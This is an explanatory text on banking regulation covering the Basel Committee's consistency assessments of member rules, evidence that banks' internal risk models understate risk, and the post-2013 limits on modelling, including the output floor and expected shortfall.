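Brazil is the clearest case of a member acting on a peer review. In 2017, the FSB recommended changes to Brazil's regulation of investment funds, and in a later review of the same topic it concluded that Brazil had "largely addressed" them. The FSB was judging the response to its own advice, and Brazil might have made some of the changes anyway. Still, the later review was a much better check than the short progress note the *Handbook* requires, because a new team examined what Brazil had done.

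## The Basel Committee checks its members' rules, from 2012

The FSB asks its members how they apply international standards. The Basel Committee checks compliance with its own standards more closely, by having foreign experts read each member's banking rules line by line. In 2010 its members agreed on a new accord, Basel III, which required more and better capital and set common minimums for banks' liquidity. They completed it between 2017 and 2020 with new rules for calculating RWA. The Committee cannot impose the accord on its members, so in 2012 it set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) to check whether they were putting it into law.

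The Basel Committee's *RCAP* divides the programme into three parts: timeliness (whether a member has adopted the standard yet), consistency (whether its rules match the Basel text) and outcomes (whether banks with the same risks report the same RWA). To study outcomes, the Committee has had banks in different countries run identical test portfolios. It is waiting for the new RWA rules to take full effect before it does more of this work.

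### Who has adopted the final rules

The final part of Basel III was due on 1 January 2023. The Basel Committee (2026) reports that by 30 September 2026, three-quarters of members had published all the rules, but only 47% had all of them in force. The new credit-risk rules and the output floor each applied in about 85% of members. The output floor stops modelled risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. The market-risk rules applied in fewer than half of members.

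The Committee expects members to have nearly finished implementing Basel III by the middle of 2027. This forecast relies on members' own reports and leaves out Russia, which has sent no update since September 2021. It also counts members rather than banks, so the United States has the same weight as Argentina. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) point out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the latest US proposal had no implementation date.

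Lateness can now affect a member's grade. The Committee will list a member as non-compliant if it has not published its final RWA rules by 1 January 2028. It will remove that grade once the member publishes the rules, even if banks do not have to apply them yet.

### How an assessment works

An assessment takes about a year under the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025). The country being assessed first compares its rules with the standard. The Committee's secretary general then appoints a team leader, usually a senior official from another member, and the secretariat recruits the team. A team assessing the RWA rules typically has six experts, all independent of the country. The leader and the country agree on a sample of banks to supply data. These banks normally hold at least 60% of the relevant banking assets.

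Two experts work on each part of the rules. One marks everything that does not clearly match the Basel text, and the other removes differences in wording that change nothing in practice. The team sends the remaining differences to the country and asks for explanations and data. It may also visit the country, and it can meet banks without the national authorities present.

The team then judges how much each gap matters, mainly by its effect on the sample banks' reported ratios. Suppose a bank has capital of 12 and RWA of 100 under national rules, a ratio of 12%. If its RWA would be 104 under the Basel text, its ratio would be 11.5%, so the national rules overstate the ratio by almost half a percentage point. The team must also consider whether a gap that is harmless today could become material within three years, for example because more banks enter the business concerned. Some gaps, such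 as a missing requirement on how banks govern their internal models, have no measurable effect on a ratio. The team uses its judgement for these, which can lower the grade based on the measured effects but not raise it.

Because of the output floor, the team has to measure the effect of removing all the gaps together. Suppose a bank's modelled RWA is 80 and its standardised RWA is 100. The floor is 72.5% of standardised RWA, or 72.5. The country's standardised approach has two concessions, each of which lowers the bank's standardised RWA by 6. Removing either one raises the floor to 76.9, which is still below 80, so each concession seems to have no effect. Removing both raises the floor to 81.2, and the bank's RWA rises from 80 to 81.2.

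There are four grades, for each part of the rules and for the whole:

| Grade | Combined effect of the gaps on financial stability or fair competition |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

These definitions contain no numbers, so the line between "limited" and "significant" is a matter of judgement. Under one guideline, the overall grade should be no more than one step above the worst grade for any part. The third grade was called "materially non-compliant" until 2025, when the Committee gave it a milder name, a year after deciding to keep the old one in the Basel Core Principles.

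About three months before publication, the country receives the draft report with its provisional grades. It can still improve them by amending its rules before an agreed cut-off date. The team grades the amended rules even if banks have up to six months to apply them. In exceptional cases the country can ask for more time, normally no more than three months.

A separate review team of three or four people then checks whether the grades fit the findings. The country or either team can escalate a dispute to a Peer Review Board, normally the Committee's chair and three other senior figures. The full Committee approves the report by consensus, with any minority view in a footnote. The country can comment at the Committee's meeting but takes no part in the decision, and the published report includes the country's reply.

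### The EU's grade in 2014

On 5 December 2014 the Basel Committee published *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* and *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States*. According to both reports, the Committee had already assessed seven other members, including China, Japan and Switzerland, and found them all compliant.

| | European Union | United States |
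|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 parts | 7 parts |
| Largely compliant | 4 parts | 4 parts |
| Materially non-compliant | IRB approach | Securitisation; standardised approach to market risk |
| Non-compliant | Counterparty credit risk | None |
| Overall | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

Three EU provisions did most of the damage, two of them in the rules on credit-risk models.

The first was a discount on loans to small and medium-sized firms. Basel III had raised the usual capital requirement from 8% to 10.5% of RWA by adding a buffer. The EU's 2013 capital law multiplied the requirement for these loans by 0.7619, which is 8 ÷ 10.5. A loan with RWA of €1 million therefore still needed €80,000 of capital rather than €105,000.

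The EU also let banks with IRB permission leave some loans and bonds, including government debt, out of their models permanently. Banks could then use the standardised approach for these assets, which gave a zero risk weight to EU governments' debt in their own currency. In the earlier example of the IRB formula, a borrower with a 0.5% probability of default had a risk weight of about 70%. A bank holding €1 billion of bonds from a government with the same inputs would have needed about €56 million of capital under the model, and none under the exemption.

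The third provision concerned derivatives. A bank can lose money on a derivative when the other side becomes less creditworthy, even if it never defaults. Basel III added a capital charge for this risk, known as the credit valuation adjustment (CVA) charge. The EU exempted contracts with non-financial companies and public bodies from it. *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, attributes these departures to a political wish to steer bank lending towards governments and companies.

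The EU's institutions disagreed about how to respond. The leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament called the Committee "a body that is working without legitimacy and without any transparency". The European Commission's *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) was politer. It welcomed the programme but argued that some findings were matters of interpretation and that the method might exaggerate their severity. Legislators had deliberately introduced the discount for smaller firms to protect lending and jobs. All 20 banks in the sample had far more capital than the minimum, even after correcting for the differences. The EU also applied rules designed for large international banks to all of its 8,000 banks, which required some flexibility.

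The last two arguments are weak. A bank can be well capitalised and still report a ratio that overstates its strength, and investors who compare it with a Canadian bank need to know by how much. On the 8,000 banks, Bruegel points out that the Basel standards apply only to large international ones. The EU could have avoided a compliance problem by limiting the concessions to small and mid-sized banks. The point about legislators is stronger. It explains why a report by technical experts was unlikely to change the rules, though it does not make them consistent with Basel III. Fixing the main problems required new EU legislation, as the rating agency Fitch noted in The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014).

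The EU changed its capital law in 2019 and 2024 but kept most of what the Committee had criticised. The 2019 revision extended the discount for smaller firms to larger loans, and the 2024 revision kept both the discount and the derivatives exemption. On the use of models, the Committee instead moved its standard closer to EU law. The final Basel III rules let a bank use the IRB approach for one class of loans without extending it to all the others.

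### The American complaint

The two weak American grades came from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. The act prohibits banking regulations from referring to credit agencies' ratings, which the Basel text used to set some risk weights, so US regulators had to write a substitute.

Carney (2025), in *Modernizing the Basel Committee's RCAP*, argues on behalf of the American Bankers Association, a trade group, that this was unfair. US agencies had found that their substitute formula for securitisations required more capital on average than the Basel method. Other US rules go well beyond the Basel minimum, including a floor for modelled RWA at 100% of the standardised figure, an extra charge for the largest banks and demanding stress tests. Carney wants assessors to consider how much capital a country requires in total, as well as how closely each rule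 follows the Basel text.

The Committee counts a stricter rule as compliant but does not let it offset a weaker one elsewhere. There are good reasons for this. A country can repeal its stricter rules and keep the weaker ones, and Carney's article calls for rolling back the stricter American rules. Also, if two countries measure RWA differently, their capital ratios are not comparable, however high the requirements are. But the complaint about securitisation has some merit, because the US formula appears to require more capital for the same kind of asset. Most readers would take "materially non-compliant" to mean that it requires less. Still, a formula that is stricter on average can be looser for some securitisations, which would give banks a reason to buy those.

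The EU and US grades were also closer than they looked. Under today's guideline on the worst-graded part, each would have received the best overall grade open to it. Without the "non-compliant" grade for the derivatives exemption, the EU could have received the same overall grade as the United States.

### Members as judges

The experts who grade a country work for governments that the same programme will also grade. They may be lenient because they hope for leniency later, or severe because the country's banks compete with banks from their own countries. The assessment of the United States had both risks. A Swiss official led the team, and five of its seven other members came from the European Commission or from EU countries' authorities, according to Bruegel. The EU was awaiting its own grade at the time.

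The team nevertheless gave the United States a better grade than the EU received on the same day from a team under a Canadian official, which is some evidence against rivalry as a motive. Leniency is harder to rule out. In 2012 a preliminary assessment graded the EU's draft definition of capital as materially non-compliant, largely because of how it treated banks' insurance subsidiaries and the capital of cooperative banks. The EU kept these provisions, but in 2014 the grade rose to largely compliant. According to Bruegel, EU negotiators convinced the assessors that the effect was smaller than they had thought. The negotiators may have been right. Bruegel considers the process rigorous and balanced overall, and each report names the assessors, the reviewers and the sample banks, so readers could identify who was responsible for a biased report.

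### What a poor grade can change

The Committee cannot fine a member or restrict its banks. A country that departs from the standards risks its reputation and, perhaps, its influence. Bruegel quotes a policymaker's phrase that "compliance is influence", meaning that a country that applies the standards faithfully has more say in the next ones. The EU's experience gives little support for this, since the EU kept its main exemptions and the final accord still moved towards its position on the use of models.

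There is better evidence that countries change their rules before they get a grade. In December 2014, after 11 reports, the Committee wrote that many of the assessed members had already amended their regulations. It gave no number, and a count of corrections would be hard to interpret anyway, because fixing a phrase that no bank relied on would count as much as closing a gap worth billions. The team grades the amended rules, so a country can be graded "compliant" after making many corrections, and the grades alone understate the programme's effect.

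South Korea is a recent example. From late 2025 the Committee assessed six countries' rules on the leverage ratio. These rules require banks to hold tier 1 capital of at least 3% of their total exposures, without risk weights. According to *은행 과도한 빚 막는 한국의 자본규제가 국제 평가서 최고 등급 받았다* (이, 2026), South Korea's supervisor amended its detailed regulations during the assessment, and the country received the top grade in October 2026, ahead of Britain and Canada. *한국 은행들 국제기준 완벽히 맞췄다"…단순기본자본비율 평가서 최고등급 획득* (박, 2026) notes that in 2016 the Committee had rated the country's risk-based capital rules only largely compliant.

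The Korean supervisor could rewrite the regulations itself, but in the EU and the United States the worst grades came from legislators' choices. The programme seems to work best on gaps that a regulator can close without a parliament's approval, and often nobody wanted to defend those gaps.

### The new round, and what it leaves out

In December 2025 the Committee published its first reports on Britain alone, which it had previously assessed as part of the EU. The Basel Committee (2025) found British rules largely compliant in two areas, neither of which depends on internal models. The rules on large exposures limit how much a bank can lend to one borrower, and those on stable funding limit how far it can finance long-term loans with money that may soon be withdrawn.

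The Committee is only beginning the reviews that matter for models, which cover the final RWA rules and give separate grades for the IRB approach, internal models for market risk and the output floor. It planned to publish the report on Hong Kong in the last quarter of 2026, those on Japan, South Korea and Singapore a year later, and those on the EU, Switzerland and the United States in the second quarter of 2029. The EU's report would then come more than fourteen years after its last full capital assessment and six years after the rules were due.

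The RCAP teams check whether a country's rules match the Basel text. They do not assess supervision or verify that banks follow the rules. Switzerland's capital rules received the top grade in 2013, a year before the IMF criticised its supervisor's weak legal basis. An RCAP team would also have found nothing wrong with the EU rule on averaging default rates, even though ECB inspectors found several banks breaking it.

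The Committee leaves the review of supervision to the IMF. This is reasonable, because six experts cannot inspect a country's banks in a few months. Bruegel adds that good rules make good enforcement much easier. But the IMF's assessors do not have to test individual models either, so a country can do well in both reviews even if its banks' models understate risk.

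## Do banks understate risk? Portfolio comparisons and studies of incentives

Since 2013, regulators and economists have tested whether banks' models understate risk. Regulators gave many banks the same portfolio and compared the results. Economists checked whether banks' estimates were lower where a low estimate saved more capital.

Banks can estimate different levels of risk for the same portfolio without any of them cheating. Suppose five banks estimate the default rate of a group of borrowers whose true rate is 1%, and get 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2%. Their errors cancel out across the banking system. Now suppose one bank builds all five models and submits the one that gives 0.8%. Each model is defensible, but the bank's capital requirement is too low, and if every bank does the same, so is the whole system's. Beyer and Kund, in *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital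 add-ons in internal ratings-based models*, cite a theory of this kind by Leitner and Yilmaz (2019), in which a bank has many possible models and discloses only one. To tell honest differences from strategic bias, a researcher needs to know either the true risk or whether the errors match the banks' incentives.

### One trading portfolio, seventeen answers

The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) describes the first exercise on trading books, which involved 15 banks. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes the second, in which 17 banks in nine countries received 35 invented portfolios of shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and credit derivatives. For two weeks in June 2013, the banks calculated each portfolio's VaR every day and its stressed VaR every week. International teams of supervisors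 then visited six of the banks to find out why the results differed. The Committee used only results from models that supervisors had approved, so this exercise, unlike the 1994 trial, tested models that already determined banks' capital.

The largest portfolio combined all the others. One bank's model implied a capital requirement of €6.3 million for it, and another's implied €19.7 million. The median was €15.3 million.

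In the first exercise, about a quarter of the variation came from differences in the multipliers that supervisors had set for individual banks. In the second, the Committee recalculated the results with every multiplier at 3, and the standard deviation for the largest portfolio rose slightly, from 26% to 30% of the mean. Supervisors had apparently tended to use multipliers as intended, giving higher ones to banks whose models produced lower figures.

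Most of the spread came from the banks' modelling choices, such as how many years of prices to use. When the Committee applied the same data period, the same conversion to ten days and the same method of reading off the 99% loss, about a third of the spread in VaR disappeared. The rest arose because banks calculated different profits and losses for the same positions on the same past days. Banks also differed in how much they estimated that diversification reduces risk. One bank's VaR for the combined positions was 40% of the sum of its separate VaRs, while another's was 13%.

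The Committee did not judge which answers were right. The bank at €6.3 million may have understated its risk, or the bank at €19.7 million may have overstated it. The portfolios were also small and artificial, so they show how far models could diverge but not how far banks' actual requirements do. For example, ten banks also modelled seven portfolios of hedged securitised debt. A capital floor affected only four of the 68 results, but four of the ten banks said the same floor raised the requirement for their real positions.

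A narrower spread in banks' estimates is not always better, either. The Committee wanted some diversity because identical models could make the financial system less stable. Banks can also agree and still be wrong, so agreement would have been falsely reassuring about the mortgage securities that several banks misjudged in 2007.

### Thirty-two banks rate the same borrowers

For loans, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) used two methods, one of which was to examine supervisory data on more than 100 major banks. Average risk weights varied considerably across these banks. Most of the variation came from differences in what the banks owned, as the rules intend. A bank that holds mostly home mortgages should have a lower average risk weight than one that lends mostly to small companies. But differences in the practices of banks and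 supervisors also had a material effect.

To isolate the banks' part in this, the Committee had 32 international banks rate the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on the level of risk, both in the probability of default (PD) and in the loss given default (LGD). For some outliers, these differences could move a capital ratio of 10% by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, though most banks fell within a narrower range.

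Suppose a bank has capital of 10 and, on typical estimates, RWA of 100, giving a capital ratio of 10%. Its RWA would be about 83 and its ratio 12% using the most optimistic outlier's estimates, or 125 and 8% using the most cautious outlier's. If two banks with the same loans and capital used these two sets of estimates, an investor would see one as strong and the other as weak.

The agreement on ranking is not very reassuring, because a bank can rank its borrowers correctly and still set every PD too low. The banks agreed most about companies and least about governments, which default so rarely that there is little data on them. Honest analysts would also disagree most where data is scarce, but scarce data makes it easier for a bank to defend a convenient estimate.

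### The European results of June 2026

EU law requires supervisors to repeat such comparisons every year. In the latest exercise on trading books, which covered 43 banks, the spread in VaR remained historically low but was wider for stressed VaR (EBA, 2026). The exercise also tested the new standardised approach, where the rules fix the formula and banks have much less room to choose a favourable answer. The main part of that calculation still showed an average dispersion of 8%. Some of the differences came from how banks converted currencies and assigned shares to industries, so a few per cent of disagreement is normal even when banks don't use their own models.

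The EBA (2026) report on credit risk finds that banks' PDs for companies, other banks and mortgages have converged since 2015. For companies, nearly all banks' average PDs lay within a range of 3.5 percentage points in 2015 and 2.5 in 2025. The range for the middle half of banks hardly changed, so the convergence came from the outliers. LGDs converged little, if at all. They depend on collateral and on national insolvency courts, but differences in collateral explained only 15% of the variation in banks' average LGDs for companies.

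National supervisors and the ECB then judged whether each bank's deviations from the benchmark were justified. For several types of loan, they found 10 to 13% of the estimates unjustifiably low, but they seldom found more than 5% unjustifiably high. If banks were making only random mistakes, the two figures should be closer. But EU law requires supervisors to look for underestimates and correct them, so the gap may arise because they examine low estimates more strictly.

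The EBA also compared banks' PDs with the default rates of the previous ten years, and on average the PDs were higher for every type of loan. This is evidence against general understatement, but those ten years leave out the financial crisis and the euro-area debt crisis, and a PD is supposed to reflect bad years too. PDs also varied widely between banks. Banks with higher default rates generally reported higher PDs, but the PDs of banks with different default rates overlapped so much that past defaults could not explain the spread. In some household portfolios, defaults have been rising faster than PDs since 2022.

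### The same German company at two banks

The most persuasive evidence of bias comes from Germany. From 2007, German banks moved their loan portfolios to the IRB approach one at a time, over up to five years, as the supervisor approved each model. During the transition, one bank's loan to a company could be under a model while another bank's loan to the same company still had a fixed weight. Both banks reported a PD for the company, but only the first bank's capital requirement depended on the PD it reported.

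Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap. Their central bank data covered loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. In the first year, the data included more than 66,000 lending relationships at the 45 German banks that adopted IRB. A PD describes the company, not the loan, so two banks lending to the same company were estimating the same number. For the same company in the same year, the PD was 22 to 29% lower when the bank's capital requirement depended on it, which reduced that requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

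In the earlier example of the IRB formula, a loan of 100 million to a company with a PD of 0.5% needed 5.57 million of capital. A bank that estimated the PD a quarter lower, at 0.375%, would need 4.86 million.

The modelled loans looked safer on paper but not in their results:

| | Loans under models | Same banks' loans still under fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, by year | 2.1 to 3.0% | 1.9 to 2.6% |
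| Average risk weight | 49% | 59% (if the IRB formula had applied) |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the banks' modelled loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. They could work out interest rates for only a small part of the sample, but those rates suggest that the banks charged for risk that their PDs left out.

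The recession does not explain the understatement. Estimates based on past data are usually too low in a downturn, but the same banks' PDs for loans under fixed weights were not too low, and the gap lasted through the recovery. Poor models do not explain it either. Supervisors generally approved the best models first, and those models were better at predicting which borrowers would default. The understatement was also greatest where banks had the most to gain from it: for low-risk companies, where a small cut in the PD saves the most capital, and at banks that had less capital or held mainly loans.

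Behn and colleagues write that their study is not about "explicit manipulation" or "outright fraud". They found no significant fall in a company's PD when its existing loans moved to the IRB approach. But among loans under models, PDs for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than PDs for loans made in the year before it. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For instance, a loan officer who hears that a borrower's main customer is in trouble may be less inclined to record it if doing so will raise the bank's capital requirement.

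Banks might also have moved the portfolios with the most optimistic models first. Behn and colleagues think the supervisor's checks made that difficult, but banks could have done it without altering any figures, so a supervisor looking for falsified estimates would have found none. In either case, the bank ends up with too little capital.

### Banks that share a loan in the United States

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared banks that each held part of the same syndicated loan, a large loan that several banks make together. They used quarterly figures from 15 very large US and foreign banks for 2010 to 2013, covering 14,870 credit facilities. For each facility, they measured how far a bank's PD was from the median PD of the banks in the syndicate. One bank's PDs averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above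 it.

Banks with less capital reported lower PDs. When a bank's ratio of tier 1 capital to RWA was 1 percentage point lower, its PDs were on average 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with a typical PD of 0.7%. Across a portfolio, the difference in PDs between a bank with little capital and one with a lot could reach 1 percentage point, enough to change RWA by a third. LGDs showed no such relationship with capital.

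Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time, and found that when a bank's capital ratio fell, its PDs fell relative to other banks'. The pattern therefore does not seem to come only from lasting differences in how boldly banks view risk. The relationship was even stronger among banks that had arranged the loan. Those banks have other reasons to take part, so the pattern is probably not due to weaker banks joining only the syndicates they feel optimistic about. Lower PDs also raise a bank's reported capital ratio, but that effect on its own would link low PDs to high capital ratios, the opposite of what the study found. Finally, the PDs of banks with little capital explained less of the variation in interest rates on their loans, which suggests that these banks knew things about borrowers that they left out of the PDs.

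The study covers only fifteen banks, and when Plosser and Santos looked at just the American ones, the result was no longer statistically significant on one of their two measures of capital. Some banks were still in a trial period, when the models did not yet determine their capital. Because the study compares the banks' PDs with one another and not with later defaults, it cannot show whose were right, and the banks with more capital may have been too cautious.

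Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk most for safe borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found the largest effect for risky ones. The results can be reconciled because the German study measured proportional differences and the American one measured percentage points. Lowering a PD of 0.5% by a fifth changes it by 0.1 percentage points, while lowering a PD of 5% by a tenth changes it by 0.5. Both teams argued that the shape of the capital formula would lead one to expect their result, but if the same theory can explain either pattern, neither is strong support for it. The link both studies found between understated risk and weak capital is better evidence.

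### VaR exceptions and average risk weights

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) looked for the same link in trading books, where daily results provide a check on the bank's figures. They found that banks had more VaR exceptions in the quarter after their equity fell. A bank that understated its VaR to save capital would produce this pattern, but so would turbulent markets, which can cause trading losses that reduce equity and then further losses that exceed the VaR. Looking at the next quarter only partly separates the two explanations, because turbulence can last for months. Their result is compatible with earlier studies that found banks overstating VaR in calm years, because a bank with plenty of capital gains little from understating it.

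Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014) studied 115 banks in 21 countries and found that the ratio of RWA to total assets fell after supervisors approved a bank for IRB. The fall alone is weak evidence that banks understated risk, because the Basel Committee wanted banks to benefit from adopting better methods, and banks with safe loans had the most reason to apply. The fall was larger at banks with little capital and in countries with weaker supervision, which is stronger evidence. Beyer and Kund also cite the study as evidence that banks exploit the rules more where the rules are complex.

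### How common is it?

None of these studies shows that most banks understate their risk, and some recent evidence suggests that many do not. Beyer and Kund examined 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 after which the ECB or national supervisors required banks to hold more capital until they repaired a model. The extra capital came to tens of billions of euros, while the ECB's fines over the same period totalled €44.3 million. But Beyer and Kund note that inspections often end without such a requirement, and that many banks add their own margins for error. They cite supervisory data from a 2026 paper by Casellina and colleagues, which suggest that a sizeable share of models do not underestimate risk.

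Beyer and Kund also found that a few severe faults, rather than the number of faults, explained nearly all the extra capital. Most of the severe faults concerned how banks handled their data. That looks more like carelessness than strategy, though a bank has less reason to correct an error that saves it money.

The EBA has recently added another comparison, between the PDs banks use to calculate capital and those they use in their published accounts to set aside money for expected losses. If banks lowered their PDs only to save capital, the accounting PDs should usually be higher, but they are usually lower. At the median bank using the advanced approach, the accounting PD was 81% of the capital PD for larger companies and 63% for mortgages. This is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because the capital rules require minimum values and safety margins that the accounting rules do not,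 and because a low accounting PD raises reported profit. For each type of loan, about a quarter of banks had a higher PD in their accounts than in their capital calculation. Some of these differences are legitimate, since accounting PDs respond faster to the economy, but supervisors could sensibly examine these banks first.

Together, the studies are good evidence that banks' errors tend to lower their capital requirements when capital is scarce and the borrower is hard for outsiders to judge. The size of the bias is less certain. The German estimate is the best available, but it covers only loans to companies in one country during five unusual years, and does not cover mortgages.

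### Whether stricter supervision reduced the bias

Banks seem to understate risk less when someone can check their estimates. Plosser and Santos found a weaker link between banks' capital and their PDs for publicly traded companies, which have more information available about them. Behn and colleagues found smaller effects for the few German companies with a credit agency rating, which a supervisor could compare with the bank's own.

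It is harder to judge what supervisors have achieved since then, because the German data end in 2012 and the American data in 2013, before the ECB became a supervisor and began its Targeted Review. That review raised banks' RWA, so it must have removed some understatement, whatever the cause. Supervisors could repeat the syndicate comparison, since banks still share loans, but the German comparison is hard to repeat because it depended on a transition period that has ended.

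The convergence of PDs since 2015 is probably partly due to stricter rules and inspections, as the EBA believes. But banks can also converge in response to the comparisons. Plosser and Santos warned that a bank that knows its supervisor will compare it with others may report what it expects them to report instead of its own estimate of the risk. The spread would then shrink without the average becoming more accurate.

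Repairs to the models are also late. Banks were supposed to align them with the EBA's guidelines on PD and LGD by January 2022, but in September 2025 some still had material changes planned or under way, and supervisors did not expect to finish parts of the work until 2026. In about half of their responses to the EBA, supervisors said they had not used the latest benchmarks to identify new underestimates, often because they were already dealing with known ones.

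## Regulators restrict what banks may model, 2013 to 2026

By 2013 regulators knew that banks' models gave very different results for identical portfolios. They had mostly tried to improve the models until then, but now they also began to ask how far capital requirements should depend on models at all.

### The dog and the frisbee

In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, and Vasileios Madouros, an economist there, argued that bank regulators should prefer simple rules. The title refers to how a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that it always sees the frisbee at roughly the same angle. The Basel accord had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to more than 600. The law professor James Kwak highlighted their point that banks' models might contain millions of parameters, which banks had to estimate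 from short histories of data (Kwak, 2012).

Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers in ten grades of 100, with true default rates spread evenly from 0.55% to 1.45%. After one year of data, separate estimates for each grade are typically wrong by about 1 percentage point, because each depends on one or two defaults. A single average for all the borrowers ignores the differences between grades but is typically wrong by only about 0.4 points. After twenty independent years of data, the separate estimates are more accurate, with a typical error of 0.2 points compared with 0.3 for the single average. The best rule therefore depends on how much data there is, and banks have little data on rare losses.

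Haldane and Madouros also compared how well different measures would have predicted bank failures. They found that simple measures such as the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, did better than risk-weighted ones (Bank of England, 2012). Haldane and Madouros wanted regulators to give the leverage ratio the same standing as risk-weighted ratios, to consider fixed weights for broad classes of assets, and to rely less on detailed rules and more on supervisors' judgement.

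Defenders of risk-sensitive rules replied that regulators had already tried simple risk weights in the 1988 Accord, and banks had exploited them. A leverage ratio is cruder still, because it requires as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a property speculator. A bank constrained by the ratio can therefore earn more by swapping the bond for the loan. The evidence on failures also came largely from a period when many countries had no leverage requirement. A measure may predict failures well while banks have no reason to manipulate it, but stop doing so once it determines how much capital they need.

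Both sides had a good case. The Basel Committee published a discussion paper on the trade-off in July 2013 and eventually combined the two approaches. Banks kept many of their models, but simpler rules would constrain them.

### What the 2017 package closed to models

In December 2017 the Committee agreed on the final part of Basel III. It banned internal models for operational risk and for shares, and restricted them for loans that rarely default.

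| | Basel II | Final Basel III |
|---|---|---|
| Operational risk | Own model allowed | Fixed formula |
| Shares | Own model allowed | Fixed weights |
| Loans to banks, and to companies with annual sales above €500 million | Foundation or advanced IRB | Foundation IRB only |
| Minimum probability of default (PD) | 0.03% | 0.05%, or 0.1% for some credit-card borrowers |
| Minimum loss given default (LGD), unsecured company loans in advanced IRB | None | 25% |

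The new operational-risk formula uses a measure of the bank's business volume, based largely on its income. The bank needs capital of 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of the rest. A bank with a volume of €10 billion therefore needs €1.47 billion. The Committee designed a multiplier based on the bank's losses over the past ten years but let countries leave it out, and the EU and Britain did. A bank there with a record of fraud and fines now needs as much capital for operational risk as an equally large bank with a clean record.

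The minimum values stop only very low estimates. In the earlier IRB example, a loan of 100 million with a PD of 0.5% and an LGD of 45% needed 5.57 million of capital. If a bank using the advanced version estimated the LGD at 15%, the requirement would fall to 1.86 million, and the new minimum of 25% would raise it to 3.09 million. But a bank can still report an LGD of 30% when the true figure is 45%. The minimums would not have affected Northern Rock, because its 15% risk weight did not require estimates below them.

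The leverage ratio would have affected Northern Rock. At the 3% minimum, a £100,000 mortgage needs £3,000 of tier 1 capital, while Northern Rock's model required £1,200. The ratio also works when every bank's model has the same error. For most banks, it is meant to be a backstop that matters only when risk weights are very low. If a bank needs tier 1 capital of 8.5% of RWA, including Basel III's standard buffer, the leverage ratio is the stricter rule once the average risk weight falls below about 35%.

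In the United States, which sets higher leverage requirements for its largest banks, the leverage ratio had become more than a backstop. The US banking agencies put the biggest banks' total leverage requirement at 99% of their risk-based requirement, in estimates reproduced in the law firm Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026). The agencies then relaxed the leverage requirement, which lowered the figure to about 77%. The Federal Reserve (2025) announced the rule in November, and it took effect on 1 April 2026.

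### A floor under the total

The output floor limits how much a bank's models can together lower its capital requirement. Suppose a bank's models give RWA of 60, while the standardised approaches give 100. The floor is 72.5% of 100, so the bank must use 72.5. At 8% of RWA, its minimum capital rises from 4.8 to 5.8. Without models it would need 8, so models can lower the standardised requirement by at most 27.5%.

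The 72.5% floor was a compromise between American negotiators, who wanted it higher, and European negotiators, who wanted it lower. It isn't an estimate of how far a good model should depart from the fixed weights.

Once a bank is at the floor, it gains nothing by making its models more optimistic. If the bank in the example cuts its modelled RWA from 60 to 50, it still needs 5.8 of capital. But a bank with modelled RWA of 90 can cut it to 72.5 and reduce its required capital by 1.4, so the floor prevents large understatements but not moderate ones.

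The floor also gives banks that reach it a reason to prefer riskier borrowers, as the 1988 rules did. For these banks, a new loan adds 72.5% of its standardised weight to RWA, whatever risk the model estimates. Under the Basel standardised approach, an unrated company's weight is normally 100%, the same as in 1988.

The EU introduced the floor at 50% in 2025 and raises it in steps to 72.5% in 2030. The bank in the example would first have to add capital in 2028, when the floor reaches 65%. Until the end of 2032, EU law also lets banks calculate the floor using a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% for some unrated companies. If such companies account for 40 of the bank's standardised RWA of 100, that total falls to 86 and the full floor falls from 72.5 to 62.4. To qualify, a company must have a PD of no more than 0.5%, which the bank estimates with its own model, so the models influence the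 floor that was supposed to limit them.

### Expected shortfall replaces VaR

The Committee revised the market-risk rules separately, in 2016 and 2019. Capital now depends on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. Suppose two desks each have 200 days of history. One desk's five worst losses are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and the other's are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 104. Both desks have a 99% VaR of roughly 13, the second-largest loss, but expected shortfall is 12 for the first desk and 30 for the second. If results follow a normal distribution, a 97.5% expected shortfall almost equals a 99% VaR, so the change matters mainly for positions that can suffer rare, very large losses.

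The bank calculates expected shortfall for a period of market stress, which replaces the separate ordinary and stressed VaR requirements. It must assume that hard-to-sell positions take up to 120 days to close, whereas the 1996 rules assumed ten days for all positions. It may count only half the diversification benefit that its model calculates between broad classes of risk. It needs a separate stressed capital charge for any risk whose price has too few real transactions behind it. The Committee also barred models for securitised debt in trading books, the kind of asset that UBS's risk system had counted as zero.

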